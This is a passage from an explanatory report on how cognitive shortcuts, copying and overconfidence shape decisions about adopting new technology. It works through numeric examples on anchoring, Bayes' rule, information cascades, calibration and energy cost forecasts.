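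A more direct test is to change how people think and compare their choices. One experiment prompted 250 people to think either intuitively or deliberately about an unattractive but potentially useful app. On a scale from 1 to 7, the intuitive group's average intention to download it was 5.25, compared with 6.30 for the deliberate group. This fits the idea that people thinking quickly judge the app's usefulness by its appearance, and it shows that fast thinking can make people too reluctant as well as too keen. However, the experiment measured only intentions, and downloading an app costs far less than replacing a payroll system.

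It is also unclear how much a theory of two systems adds to existing models. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) calls it an open question whether dual-system models predict behaviour that existing ones do not, but argues that the approach has predictive value.

### When an organisation decides

All these studies concern individual users. When an organisation adopts a technology, managers and employees make at least two decisions. Managers choose what to buy, and employees then choose how much to use it, which may undo the managers' decision. Ferratt and colleagues cite evidence that organisations use much less of their software than they could, and *User resistance to information system implementations* describes user resistance as a common cause of delayed, cancelled or underused systems.

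Buying a large system usually involves deliberation, because an organisation may require written specifications, competing bids, a business case and a committee's approval. Au and Enderwick, in *A cognitive model on attitude towards technology adoption*, studied industrial buyers and found that six beliefs affected their attitudes:

- whether the technology was compatible with what they had
- whether it would add value
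- what other benefits it would bring
- what their experience of adapting had been
- how difficult it would be
- how committed the supplier was

A good business case would cover much the same points. But a manager who favoured a supplier from the start might come to hold all six beliefs because of that preference.

Committees do not necessarily prevent quick decisions. Suppose six hospital managers are choosing a records system, and only the IT director understands the technical bids. If the elaboration likelihood model is right, the other five may rely on the director's standing instead of judging the bids themselves. On paper, six people would have agreed after months of work, even if the decision rested on the director's reaction to a demonstration.

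An organisation could check whether deliberation changes the decision by asking each committee member to write down a favourite straight after the demonstrations. If the final choice nearly always matches the early favourite, the later analysis is changing very little, though the first impressions may have been good. Researchers could test whether first impressions distort the choice by giving several committees the same documents and demonstrations but varying the order in which they see the products. If a product wins more often when committees see it first, its merits cannot explain the difference.

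## Which shortcuts shape a first judgement of a new technology?

A buyer who picks a favourite straight after a demonstration has had no time to work out costs and probabilities, so the judgement has to rest on something easier. Research points to four shortcuts: how easily examples come to mind (availability), how closely the product resembles past successes (representativeness), the first number the buyer heard (anchoring), and how much the buyer likes the product (affect). How much these mislead the buyer depends on where the examples, numbers and feelings came from.

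### Availability

People often estimate how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. This generally works because common events leave more memories than rare ones. It fails when examples are memorable for some other reason, such as being famous, dramatic or recent.

Tversky and Kahneman read people lists of well-known men and women. The men were more famous on some lists and the women on others. Each list had 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other, but 80 of 99 participants wrongly judged that the more famous sex had more names (*Availability*, 1973). Stuart McKelvie found the same effect in 1997.

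Another well-known demonstration has held up less well in later research. Most people think that more English words begin with R than have R as their third letter, although the reverse is true. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people find it easier to search their memory by first letter. But they had picked five consonants that are more common in third place, while most consonants are more common in first place. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters and found that people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies and were not well predicted by ease of recall.

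Publicity can make successful technologies easier to recall than failed ones. Suppose 100 firms install a scheduling system, which works well at 30 of them and badly at 70. Fifteen of the satisfied firms speak about it at conferences or let the supplier publish a case study, but only two of the disappointed firms say anything in public. Even a buyer who remembers all 17 stories will estimate a success rate of 88%, rather than 30%, if they treat the stories as a fair sample.

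Published stories may matter less than this example suggests. In *How Do People Judge Risks*, Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) asked students to judge the risks of various causes of death. The best predictor of their answers was how many cases they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances, and media coverage had a negligible influence. If people judge technologies the same way, a colleague's bad experience could outweigh a dozen case studies. The colleague's account has not been shaped by a supplier's marketing, but it is still only one case.

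With a very new technology, there may be no cases to recall, so people must imagine how things could go. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The correct answer is 45 for both, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight, but small committees are easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman make the same point about an expedition, which can seem extremely dangerous if someone vividly describes many possible difficulties, or too safe if the real dangers are hard to imagine. A forecast for a new system could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for the same reason.

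### Representativeness

A product that resembles past successes seems likely to succeed. But judging probability by resemblance, as people did with the student Tom W., ignores how often products of that kind succeed.

Tversky and Kahneman gave people short descriptions of individuals supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told some participants that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. The odds that a description belongs to an engineer, before reading it, are therefore 7 to 3 in one case and 3 to 7 in the other. Reading it should shift both odds by the same factor, so the final odds should still differ by a factor of (7/3) ÷ (3/7), or 5.44. But *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973) reports that the two sets of participants gave nearly the same probabilities that a description belonged to an engineer, averaging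 55% and 50%.

One description said only that Dick was 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with colleagues. These details don't help tell engineers from lawyers, so participants should have relied on the share of engineers in the group and put the chance that Dick was an engineer at 70% in one case and 30% in the other. They said 50% in both. When they had no description, they used the proportions correctly.

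Later experiments suggest that people underuse base rates more often than they ignore them. Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank (1988) had participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, so they could see that the draw was random, and these participants gave the proportions much more weight. Jonathan Koehler reviewed the research in 1996 and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues support this conclusion, because base rates swayed people who were told to disregard them.

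Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing some evidence, shows how much a base rate can matter. Suppose that 10% of rollouts of a certain kind of system meet their targets. Of those that succeed, 90% began with an impressive demonstration, but so did 40% of those that fail. After an impressive demonstration, the chance of success is

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.09 ÷ 0.45 = 0.20

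The same calculation is easier to follow with whole numbers. Of 100 rollouts, 10 succeed, and 9 of those had impressive demonstrations. The other 90 fail, and 36 of those also had impressive demonstrations. So a buyer who has just seen an impressive demonstration is looking at one of 45 rollouts, of which 9 succeed.

The demonstration doubles the chance of success from 10% to 20%. But a buyer who judges by resemblance might put the chance near 90%, because nearly all successful rollouts began with a good demonstration. The strength of this evidence depends on how often failed rollouts also begin with one. If only 10% of them did, the chance of success after a good demonstration would be 50%.

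People also make predictions that are too extreme for the evidence. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which participants read about a student teacher's performance in one practice lesson. Some rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be in five years. The two sets of scores were identical, although one lesson reveals little about a career. When the evidence and the outcome have the same average and spread, a sound prediction is

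prediction = average + *r* × (evidence − average)

where *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose booking systems save veterinary practices an average of 4 hours a week, and one practice saves 12 hours in a trial. If the correlation between trial and later results is 0.25, the practice should expect to save 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6 hours a week. An owner who predicts 12 hours will probably be disappointed, even if the system has no hidden faults.

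Small trials make this worse because their results vary more. Tversky and Kahneman told students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, and asked which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies born were boys. Of 95 students, 53 said about the same, 21 chose the larger hospital and 21 chose the smaller one. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, which would have about 55 such days, compared with about 25 at the larger one. A company that tries a tool in many small teams will likewise see some very good results by chance, and these will look like the tool's biggest successes.

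People can become more confident in a judgement without having better evidence for it. They trust a prediction more when all the information fits together, but information often fits together because it comes from one source. A supplier's brochure, a demonstration and a satisfied customer chosen by the supplier may agree perfectly, yet the buyer may learn little more from all three than from the brochure alone.

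### Anchoring

When people estimate a quantity, they often start from a number already in front of them and adjust it too little. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 for each group. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10, and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

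The starting point can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards, but not nearly enough.

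Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated 13 experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples, and found very large anchoring effects. Their version presented the anchor as a fact, for example telling participants either that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York or that it is less than 6,000 miles away. Participants therefore had some reason to consider the number, which they would not have if it came from a wheel of fortune.

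Experts are susceptible too. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment with experienced estate agents. Each agent visited a house and received ten pages of information about it and recent sales nearby. The information differed only in the seller's list price, which was up to 11% above or below the real one. Agents who saw a higher list price valued the house more highly, yet they all denied taking it into account, even after learning the results.

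One way to measure the effect is to divide the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors. For the wheel, this is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or 36%. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman gives 41% for the estate agents and 48% for business students with no experience of property. If anchoring were equally strong among software buyers, those who first heard a price of £200,000 would estimate the cost at about £40,000 more than otherwise identical buyers who first heard £100,000.

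A supplier's figure is usually more informative than a number on a wheel. It may be an accurate price for the licence, but it can mislead a buyer who uses it as the starting point for estimating something else, such as the total cost after training, repairs and lost working time. A claim that a product will save ten hours a week can anchor the benefit forecast in the same way. A buyer who thinks the claim is exaggerated may cut it to seven and feel cautious, even though similar customers saved two. The buyer's own project plan can also become an anchor.

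### Affect

Psychologists call a feeling of liking or disliking "affect". In the affect heuristic, a form of attribute substitution, people use this feeling to judge both how dangerous a technology is and how useful it is.

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic (1994) asked people to rate the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities. The more beneficial people thought something was, the less risky they tended to think it. This inverse link depended on how favourably each person viewed the technology or activity overall.

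If the link comes from a quick feeling, it should grow stronger when people have less time to think. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, tested this with 54 psychology students in Australia. The students rated the risks and benefits to Australian society of 23 items, including cars, pesticides, mobile phones and nuclear power plants. About half had to answer within 5.2 seconds, and the rest had no time limit.

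For each item, Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. The average was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The correlation was stronger under pressure for 19 of the 23 items, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Under pressure, the correlation strengthened from −0.07 to −0.30 for nuclear power plants but weakened slightly for mobile phones, from −0.44 to −0.36. They also calculated a correlation across items for each student, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme. The averages were −0.45 under pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline significance even in a one-sided test.

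In a second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives before and after reading a short text about each one. Each text covered only risk or only benefit. After reading that nuclear power was safe, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

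The texts moved the intended rating in the intended direction in only half of the trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the text experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the effect that the affect heuristic predicts.

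| The text described | Rating the text did not mention | Average change (ten-point scale) | Predicted direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | −1.01 | Yes |
| Low risk | Benefit | +0.74 | Yes |
| High benefit | Risk | −0.62 | Yes |
| Low benefit | Risk | −0.14 | No |

Hearing that a technology had little benefit did not make people think it was riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about benefits may provoke weaker feelings than information about risks. They did not repeat the time-pressure experiment, so its finding still rests on 54 students.

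### What the link between risk and benefit shows

An inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit would not be a mistake if riskier things really were less beneficial. Finucane and colleagues argue that actual risk and benefit are more likely to rise together, because society tends to ban activities that are both dangerous and useless, but they did not measure actual risks or benefits.

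The choice of items also affects the correlation between perceived risk and benefit. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) asked Swedish adults about the risks and benefits of 64 activities, ranging from reading a book and vaccination to taking ecstasy. The correlation between average perceived risk and average perceived benefit was −0.85. But most people would defend the view that taking ecstasy is more dangerous and less beneficial than vaccination, so much of that correlation could reflect real differences between the activities.

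Comparing different people's ratings of the same item avoids this problem, since the risk of nuclear power to Australia is the same whoever rates it. Even then, people may infer one quality from another. A well-built payroll system crashes less often and saves more time, so a buyer who learns that a system rarely crashes can sensibly expect a larger benefit. The stronger link between risk and benefit ratings under time pressure is harder to explain this way, because a five-second limit cannot change how risk and benefit are actually related.

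Skagerlund and colleagues had some participants rate only risk and others only benefit, and found almost the same correlation between the two ratings, −0.86. People were therefore not just adjusting one answer to match another they had already given. Finucane and colleagues also considered whether people deliberately subtract benefits from risks when asked only about risks, and this result does not rule that out.

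No one has clearly shown that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues confirmed that information about risk or benefit changes judgements of the other, but point out that people could be inferring one from the other instead of consulting their feelings. Pachur and colleagues compared explanations of how people judge causes of death and found that recall of personal experience explained the judgements better overall than feeling did. Feeling mattered more when people rated how risky a cause seemed than when they estimated how many people it killed.

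Studies of AI show the same pattern and are just as hard to interpret. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 possible effects of AI over the next decade. Across these effects, average ratings of risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in how positively people rated them. People may be weighing risks against benefits, or a general liking may produce all three ratings. The figure is also much higher than it would be for individuals, because averaging hides disagreement between people.

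*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that AI experts and the public both gave lower benefit ratings where they saw higher risks, even though a new technology can plausibly be high in both. Perceived risk had less influence on the experts' overall opinion than on the public's. A buyer who already favours a technology has reason to be wary when forecasts of low risk and high benefit seem to confirm each other, since both may come from the same first impression.

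### Can a simple rule beat a complex one?

Gigerenzer has argued since the 1990s that bias researchers judge people against the wrong standard. The rules of probability give the best answer when someone knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, as in a casino, but a buyer of new technology seldom does. He argues that ignoring some information can then make a forecast more accurate as well as quicker.

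His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best, which chooses the better of two options. The user ranks the available clues by how often each has pointed to the right option in the past. If a clue was right *R* times and wrong *W* times, its validity is

*v* = *R* ÷ (*R* + *W*)

The user then checks the clues in order, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and chooses the option that does better on it. Suppose a buyer's records show that the best clue to a successful system is whether a similar organisation has used it for two years. If only one of two products passes that test, the buyer chooses it and ignores the remaining clues. If both pass, the buyer moves on to the next clue.

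Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) tested the take-the-best rule on 20 real data sets, with questions such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate or which of two houses had sold for more. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues. On the data used to set up the methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues per decision, while regression used all the available clues, an average of 7.7.

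The reason lies in how prediction errors arise. For a forecast of a quantity, the average squared error is

error = bias² + variance + noise

Here variance is how much the forecasts would change with a different sample of past cases, and noise is unpredictable variation in the outcome. Regression estimates a weight for every clue. With few past cases, some weights reflect accidents in the sample, which raises the variance. Take-the-best may have more bias because it ignores useful clues, but it has fewer estimates to get wrong. An organisation with records of eight previous software purchases cannot reliably estimate weights for ten clues, so a detailed scoring system may be less accurate than it looks.

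The advantage on new data was only three percentage points, though, and better statistical methods can remove it. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) tested methods between regression and simple rules, which use all the clues but restrain their weights. These intermediate methods usually performed best, which suggests that limiting a method's sensitivity to small samples matters more than ignoring information.

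Take-the-best also needs a record of which clues have worked. A rule such as "choose the product I liked in the demonstration" is equally simple, but nobody has checked it in this way. Gigerenzer's evidence supports tested rules in the settings where researchers tested them, but it does not justify trusting first impressions in general.

He also complains that availability and representativeness are so vague that almost any error can be attributed to one or the other after the event. A manager might expect a project to fail because of a memorable failure or because the project resembles others that failed. Unless a researcher says in advance which should matter and how much, no result can count against the explanation. Take-the-best, by contrast, makes exact predictions that can turn out to be wrong. The complaint has some force against the label "representativeness", but less against anchoring,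 where researchers can vary the starting number and predict which way the estimates will move.

### When can a buyer trust intuition?

Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while Gary Klein studied its successes. After several years of trying to settle their differences, they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The environment must be regular enough for some signs to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

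A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players often lose a hand after making the best move, but good moves reliably improve their chances, so players can learn to recognise them. But if stock prices already reflect public information, as *Expertise* explains, the signs available to a stock picker are of little use for predicting future prices.

Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can teach people accurately only if the task is predictable. Years of work in an irregular environment may produce confidence without skill, and Kahneman and Klein warn that how sure people feel is not a reliable guide to whether they are right.

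Decisions about technology vary widely on both conditions, as these examples suggest.

| Judgement | Are there reliable signs? | Is there practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| A technician senses that an installation will fail | Yes, the same faults recur | Yes, many installations, with results in hours |
| A purchasing officer expects a regular supplier to deliver late | Often, if the supplier's habits are stable | Yes, dozens of orders a year, with recorded dates |
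| A farmer judges whether a new seed suits a field | Partly, since soil changes little but weather varies | Slowly, with one harvest a year |
| A hospital director chooses a records system | Few, since products and staff change between purchases | No, perhaps one purchase a decade, with mixed results |
| An investor predicts which new device will spread | Few | Little, with results after years |

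Small, repeated decisions come closest to meeting both conditions, while the largest and most expensive purchases usually meet neither. Learning from purchases is also hard because buyers see how the system they chose turned out but almost never how the rejected one would have done, so they may never discover that they turned down a good product.

A person can also be skilled at only part of a decision. An IT director who has inspected hundreds of programs may be good at sensing whether a product is badly built, but if the director has seen only three large rollouts, they may have no special ability to predict whether nurses will use the system.

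### Copying other adopters

Buyers who lack experience with a technology can rely on the experience of others by choosing what similar organisations have chosen. This shortcut often works well. If ten hospitals have each tested a system carefully and bought it, their decisions are better evidence than an afternoon of sales presentations at an eleventh. Copying also makes sense for products that become more useful as more people have them, such as messaging systems, even if the earlier buyers knew nothing about their quality.

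Other buyers' choices are much weaker evidence if those buyers were copying too. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch (1992) showed how such copying can arise even when everyone reasons well. Suppose clinics decide one after another whether to buy a system that is equally likely to be good or useless. Each clinic runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. It can see what earlier clinics decided but not their trial results, and it follows its own trial if the evidence is evenly balanced.

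If the first two clinics buy, the third can work out that both had favourable trials. Even if its own trial is unfavourable, that leaves two favourable results against one unfavourable result of equal strength, so the chance that the system is good is 70%. The third clinic therefore buys whatever its own trial shows. The fourth clinic knows this, so it learns nothing from the third clinic's purchase and also buys whatever its own trial shows. Every later clinic does the same. The hundredth clinic sees that 99 others have bought, but those purchases reflect the results of only two trials. Economists call this an information cascade.

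If a system is useless, the probability of two favourable trials in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability of two unfavourable ones is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Otherwise, the two results cancel out and the next pair of clinics starts afresh. The chance that all later clinics eventually adopt a useless system is therefore 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%.

Copying still gives each clinic a lower error rate than the 30% it would have if it relied on its own trial. But it wastes most of what the clinics could know together, because 100 clinics that shared their trial results would almost never be wrong. Since a cascade uses so little of this information, it is also fragile, and a few published trials with poor results could outweigh the purchases of a hundred clinics.

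Cascades occur in laboratory experiments. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt (1997) had people guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter was drawing balls from. Each person saw one ball privately and heard the earlier guesses. When the earlier guesses outweighed the evidence from their own ball, people usually followed the guesses, and sometimes a whole group settled on the wrong urn.

Copying is harder to tell from independent agreement outside the laboratory, since a good product would attract many buyers anyway. Wenjing Duan, Bin Gu and Andrew Whinston (2009) studied daily downloads from a large software website that ranked programs by popularity. Downloads jumped or dropped when a program's rank changed, which gradual changes in its quality would not explain. User reviews made no difference to downloads of the most popular program in a category but helped programs further down the list,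 so people seem to have paid least attention to other users' experience of a program when it was most popular.

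## How overconfident are forecasts of a technology's cost and spread?

Buyers who have no experience with a technology and little reason to trust other buyers' choices can turn to professional forecasts. Critics often call these forecasts overconfident, but psychologists use that word for three different errors, and a forecaster can make one without making the others.

### Three forms of overconfidence

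*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking your performance or chance of success is better than it is. A student who thinks they got five quiz questions right, but got only three, has overestimated. Overplacement means ranking yourself too high compared with other people. Overprecision means being too sure of an estimate. Researchers test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer to a question, such as how long the Nile is. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

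Overestimation and overplacement often go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy had 82 students take 18 quizzes of ten questions each and guess their scores before seeing the answers. The students overestimated their scores on the hard quizzes, guessing 1.50 on average when they got 0.71 right, and underestimated them on the easy ones, guessing 8.64 when they got 8.86. But people tend to think they did worse than others on hard tasks and better than others on easy ones.

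Moore and Healy explain both patterns by what people know. After a quiz, people have a rough sense of how they did and an even rougher sense of how others did, so they lean partly on what they expected beforehand:

estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × impression from the quiz

*w* should be larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose you expected a score of 5, but the quiz was very hard and everyone got 1. You would estimate your own score at 1.8 with a *w* of 0.2, and other people's at 2.6 with a *w* of 0.4. You would overestimate your own score and still believe that others had beaten you. A company struggling with a difficult new system could make the same two errors, overrating its own progress while assuming that its competitors are managing better.

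This theory does not predict when people will show overprecision, which Moore and Healy describe as the most persistent of the three errors. Many older studies could not separate overprecision from overestimation because they asked people to choose between two answers and say how sure they were. Someone who is too sure of having chosen correctly is making both errors.

In forecasts of quantities, overconfidence is easy to tell apart from optimism or pessimism. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a battery costing $100 today will cost between $80 and $90 in five years, and it then costs $50. The analyst was too pessimistic about the technology, because the middle of the range was $35 too high. The range was also very narrow for a five-year forecast, which is a sign of overconfidence. A range of $45 to $125 would have had the same middle and contained the result.

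### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Like bias, it shows up only over many forecasts.

If a consultant gives 90% ranges for the costs of ten unrelated systems, about nine of the ranges should contain the final cost. If eight do, the consultant may just have been unlucky, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get eight or fewer about 26% of the time. If only five do, luck is a poor explanation, because a well-calibrated forecaster would get five or fewer about once in 600 attempts. This calculation assumes that the systems are unrelated. If all ten came from one supplier that doubled its prices, the five misses would amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

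The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The consultant gave each range a 90% chance of containing the cost. Each of the five hits adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the five misses adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average is 0.41. If the consultant had said 50% for the same ranges, the score would have been 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is due to poor calibration and equals the square of the gap between 90% and 50%.

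Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes that an event has probability *q* but says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Moore and Healy paid their students by a rule of the same form, so that honest guesses earned the most.

The Brier score has a weakness when forecasters choose their own ranges. Someone who gives a 90% range of £1 to £1 billion for every system will never miss and will score 0.01, even though the range is too wide to be informative. Statisticians therefore also use a score that penalises wide ranges. For a 90% range, it is the width plus 20 times how far the true value falls outside the range, and lower is better. If a system costs £130,000, a range of £90,000 to £110,000 scores 20,000 + 20 × 20,000 = 420,000, while a range of £60,000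 to £160,000 scores 100,000. If the system had cost £100,000, the narrow range would have scored 20,000 and the wide one would still have scored 100,000.

The direction of the misses matters as well as their number. If all five systems whose costs fell outside the consultant's ranges cost more than the top of the range, the forecasts are probably too optimistic, and raising every range would help. If three cost more than the top and two cost less than the bottom, moving the ranges would help little, and the consultant needs wider ones.

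Experts differ greatly in calibration. An article in the magazine *Resources* reports that some experts' 90% ranges contain the true value less than 10% of the time, while others' contain it about as often as claimed. The average calibration of experts can therefore be a poor guide to the reliability of the particular forecast a buyer is reading.

### When a majority can rationally think it is above average

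Some well-known evidence of overconfidence does not show that people made an error. The psychologist Ola Svenson found that 77% of a group of Swedish drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. Only half can be safer than the median, so many writers have concluded that people overrate themselves. Benoît and Dubra (2007) show in *Overconfidence?* that this conclusion does not follow.

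Their example has equal numbers of low-skilled, medium-skilled and high-skilled drivers, who have an 80%, 40% and 0% chance, respectively, of causing an accident in any one period. Nobody knows their own type at first. Out of 150 drivers, 90 will get through the first period without an accident, including all 50 of the high-skilled, 30 of the medium-skilled and 10 of the low-skilled.

Each of those 90 drivers should reason that 50 of them, or 5 in 9, are highly skilled. The driver's chance of an accident in the next period is (50 × 0 + 30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.8) ÷ 90, or about 22%, compared with 40% for the population. So 60% of drivers will correctly judge, on the evidence they have, that they are probably safer than average. The other 60 drivers will judge that they are less safe than average. Together, the beliefs of all 150 match the true distribution of skill.

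In the published version, *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), Benoît and Dubra conclude that the share of people who rank themselves above average cannot by itself show overconfidence, but they do not claim that people are free of it. Their later experiments, designed to meet this objection, found people rating themselves more highly than a rational population would.

The argument applies to overplacement. If 60% of companies say they are better than average at introducing new software, they may all be reasoning well from projects that have gone smoothly so far. But it does not apply to overprecision, which is judged against outcomes rather than other people. If everyone starts from sound beliefs and updates rationally, their 90% ranges will not collectively miss half the time over many unrelated questions.

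*Rationally misplaced confidence* (Lemoine, 2024) shows mathematically that even lasting errors about one's own ability can come from rational learning. When effort and ability reinforce each other, how much people can learn about their ability from their results depends on how hard they tried, which in turn depends on how able they think they are. Overconfidence and underconfidence then fade at different speeds. The paper does not measure how much real misplaced confidence arises this way.

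### Forecasts of energy costs

The evidence on energy technology is unusually good because researchers have recorded experts' forecast ranges for years and the later costs are known. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from surveys in which experts gave ranges, and Meng and colleagues produced the others by applying two kinds of statistical model to the data available at various past dates.

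One kind assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and is known as Moore's law. The other, Wright's law, assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage, called the experience rate, each time the total amount ever installed doubles. After *n* doublings,

cost = starting cost × (1 − experience rate)ⁿ

With an experience rate of 20%, four doublings bring a cost of $100 down to about $41.

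The models did better than the experts. A range from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain the actual cost 90% of the time, and the models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. The models' middle estimates were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre that took part in the study. When Meng and colleagues then compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

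The experts were overprecise, but they were not too optimistic about costs. For five of the six technologies, the middle estimates from both the experts and the historical trends were above the actual 2019 cost.

Six technologies are a small sample, and they are related. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, which could have lowered several costs at once. The errors on five technologies may therefore reflect one unexpected change. The forecasts also covered ten years at most, and the researchers warn against concluding that models beat experts in general. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a more recent data collection, nevertheless notes that many projections remain too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

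The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall by 80% in ten years, although the cost of solar power had fallen that fast. If he is right, some experts may publish higher cost forecasts than they privately believe, and part of the error would come from concern for reputation rather than poor judgement.

A realistic range for a cost forecast based on past trends can be uncomfortably wide. Nagy and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The top of the 2030 range is more than 27 times the bottom, and the two prices would lead to very different decisions.

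Even ranges like these can leave out uncertainty about which model is right, because a range from a single model covers only uncertainty about the numbers in that model. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examined equipment for making hydrogen from water and found that several defensible models gave materially different forecasts with the same experience rate. One model might assume that all countries learn from each other's installations, and another that each country learns mostly from its own.

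### Asking experts a different question

How researchers question experts affects how sure the experts appear. Researchers who combined 19 surveys of 215 energy experts found that those interviewed in person gave wider ranges and more optimistic best-case figures than those who answered by post or online.

Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan proposed in 2021 that specialists in a technology should work with people who understand policy and adoption. In a pilot study, forecasters whom they briefed on political, economic and social factors that might affect a technology's future gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. This suggests that narrow ranges come partly from thinking only about the technology, which fits Kahneman's idea that people judge from whatever comes to mind. Wider ranges are not always better, however, and showing that the briefings improved calibration would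 require comparing both groups' ranges with what later happened.

In another method, experts rate features of a technology's design, such as how complex it is and how much builders must adapt it to each site, instead of forecasting its price. Researchers then use the record of older technologies to turn these ratings into an expected experience rate. The method deliberately replaces a hard question with an easier one, but the researchers have checked how the two are related, which a buyer who judges a product by its demonstration has not done. Solar panels, which are simple and nearly identical everywhere, have fallen fast in cost, while nuclear plants, which are complex, have not.

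Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt (2026), in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, used this approach for geothermal power plants. They report 83–100% overlap in back-tests, which apply the method to technologies whose record is already known. Overlap is a fairly lenient test because a wide range overlaps with almost anything.

Mueller and colleagues also compiled a record of all 514 geothermal plants built over seventy years, with costs for 206 of them. They estimate a global experience rate of −20%, so costs have risen by about 20% with each doubling, or 73% over three doublings. The 90% range runs from −41.2% to −2.6%. Developers used up the best sites first, and what a crew learns about drilling in one place is of limited use in another. In the United States, however, costs fell by 18% per doubling.

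The International Energy Agency (IEA), by contrast, used a survey of experts in a 2024 report to project that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. Newer designs may support that forecast because they create their own underground channels or circulate fluid through sealed pipes, so they depend less on finding natural hot water. Mueller and colleagues also assessed these designs and think they are unlikely to become cheaper around the world as quickly as other renewables did. If they are right, the experts in the IEA's survey will have overestimated how fast costs fall, whereas the experts on solar power underestimated it.

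### Why early adoption data mislead

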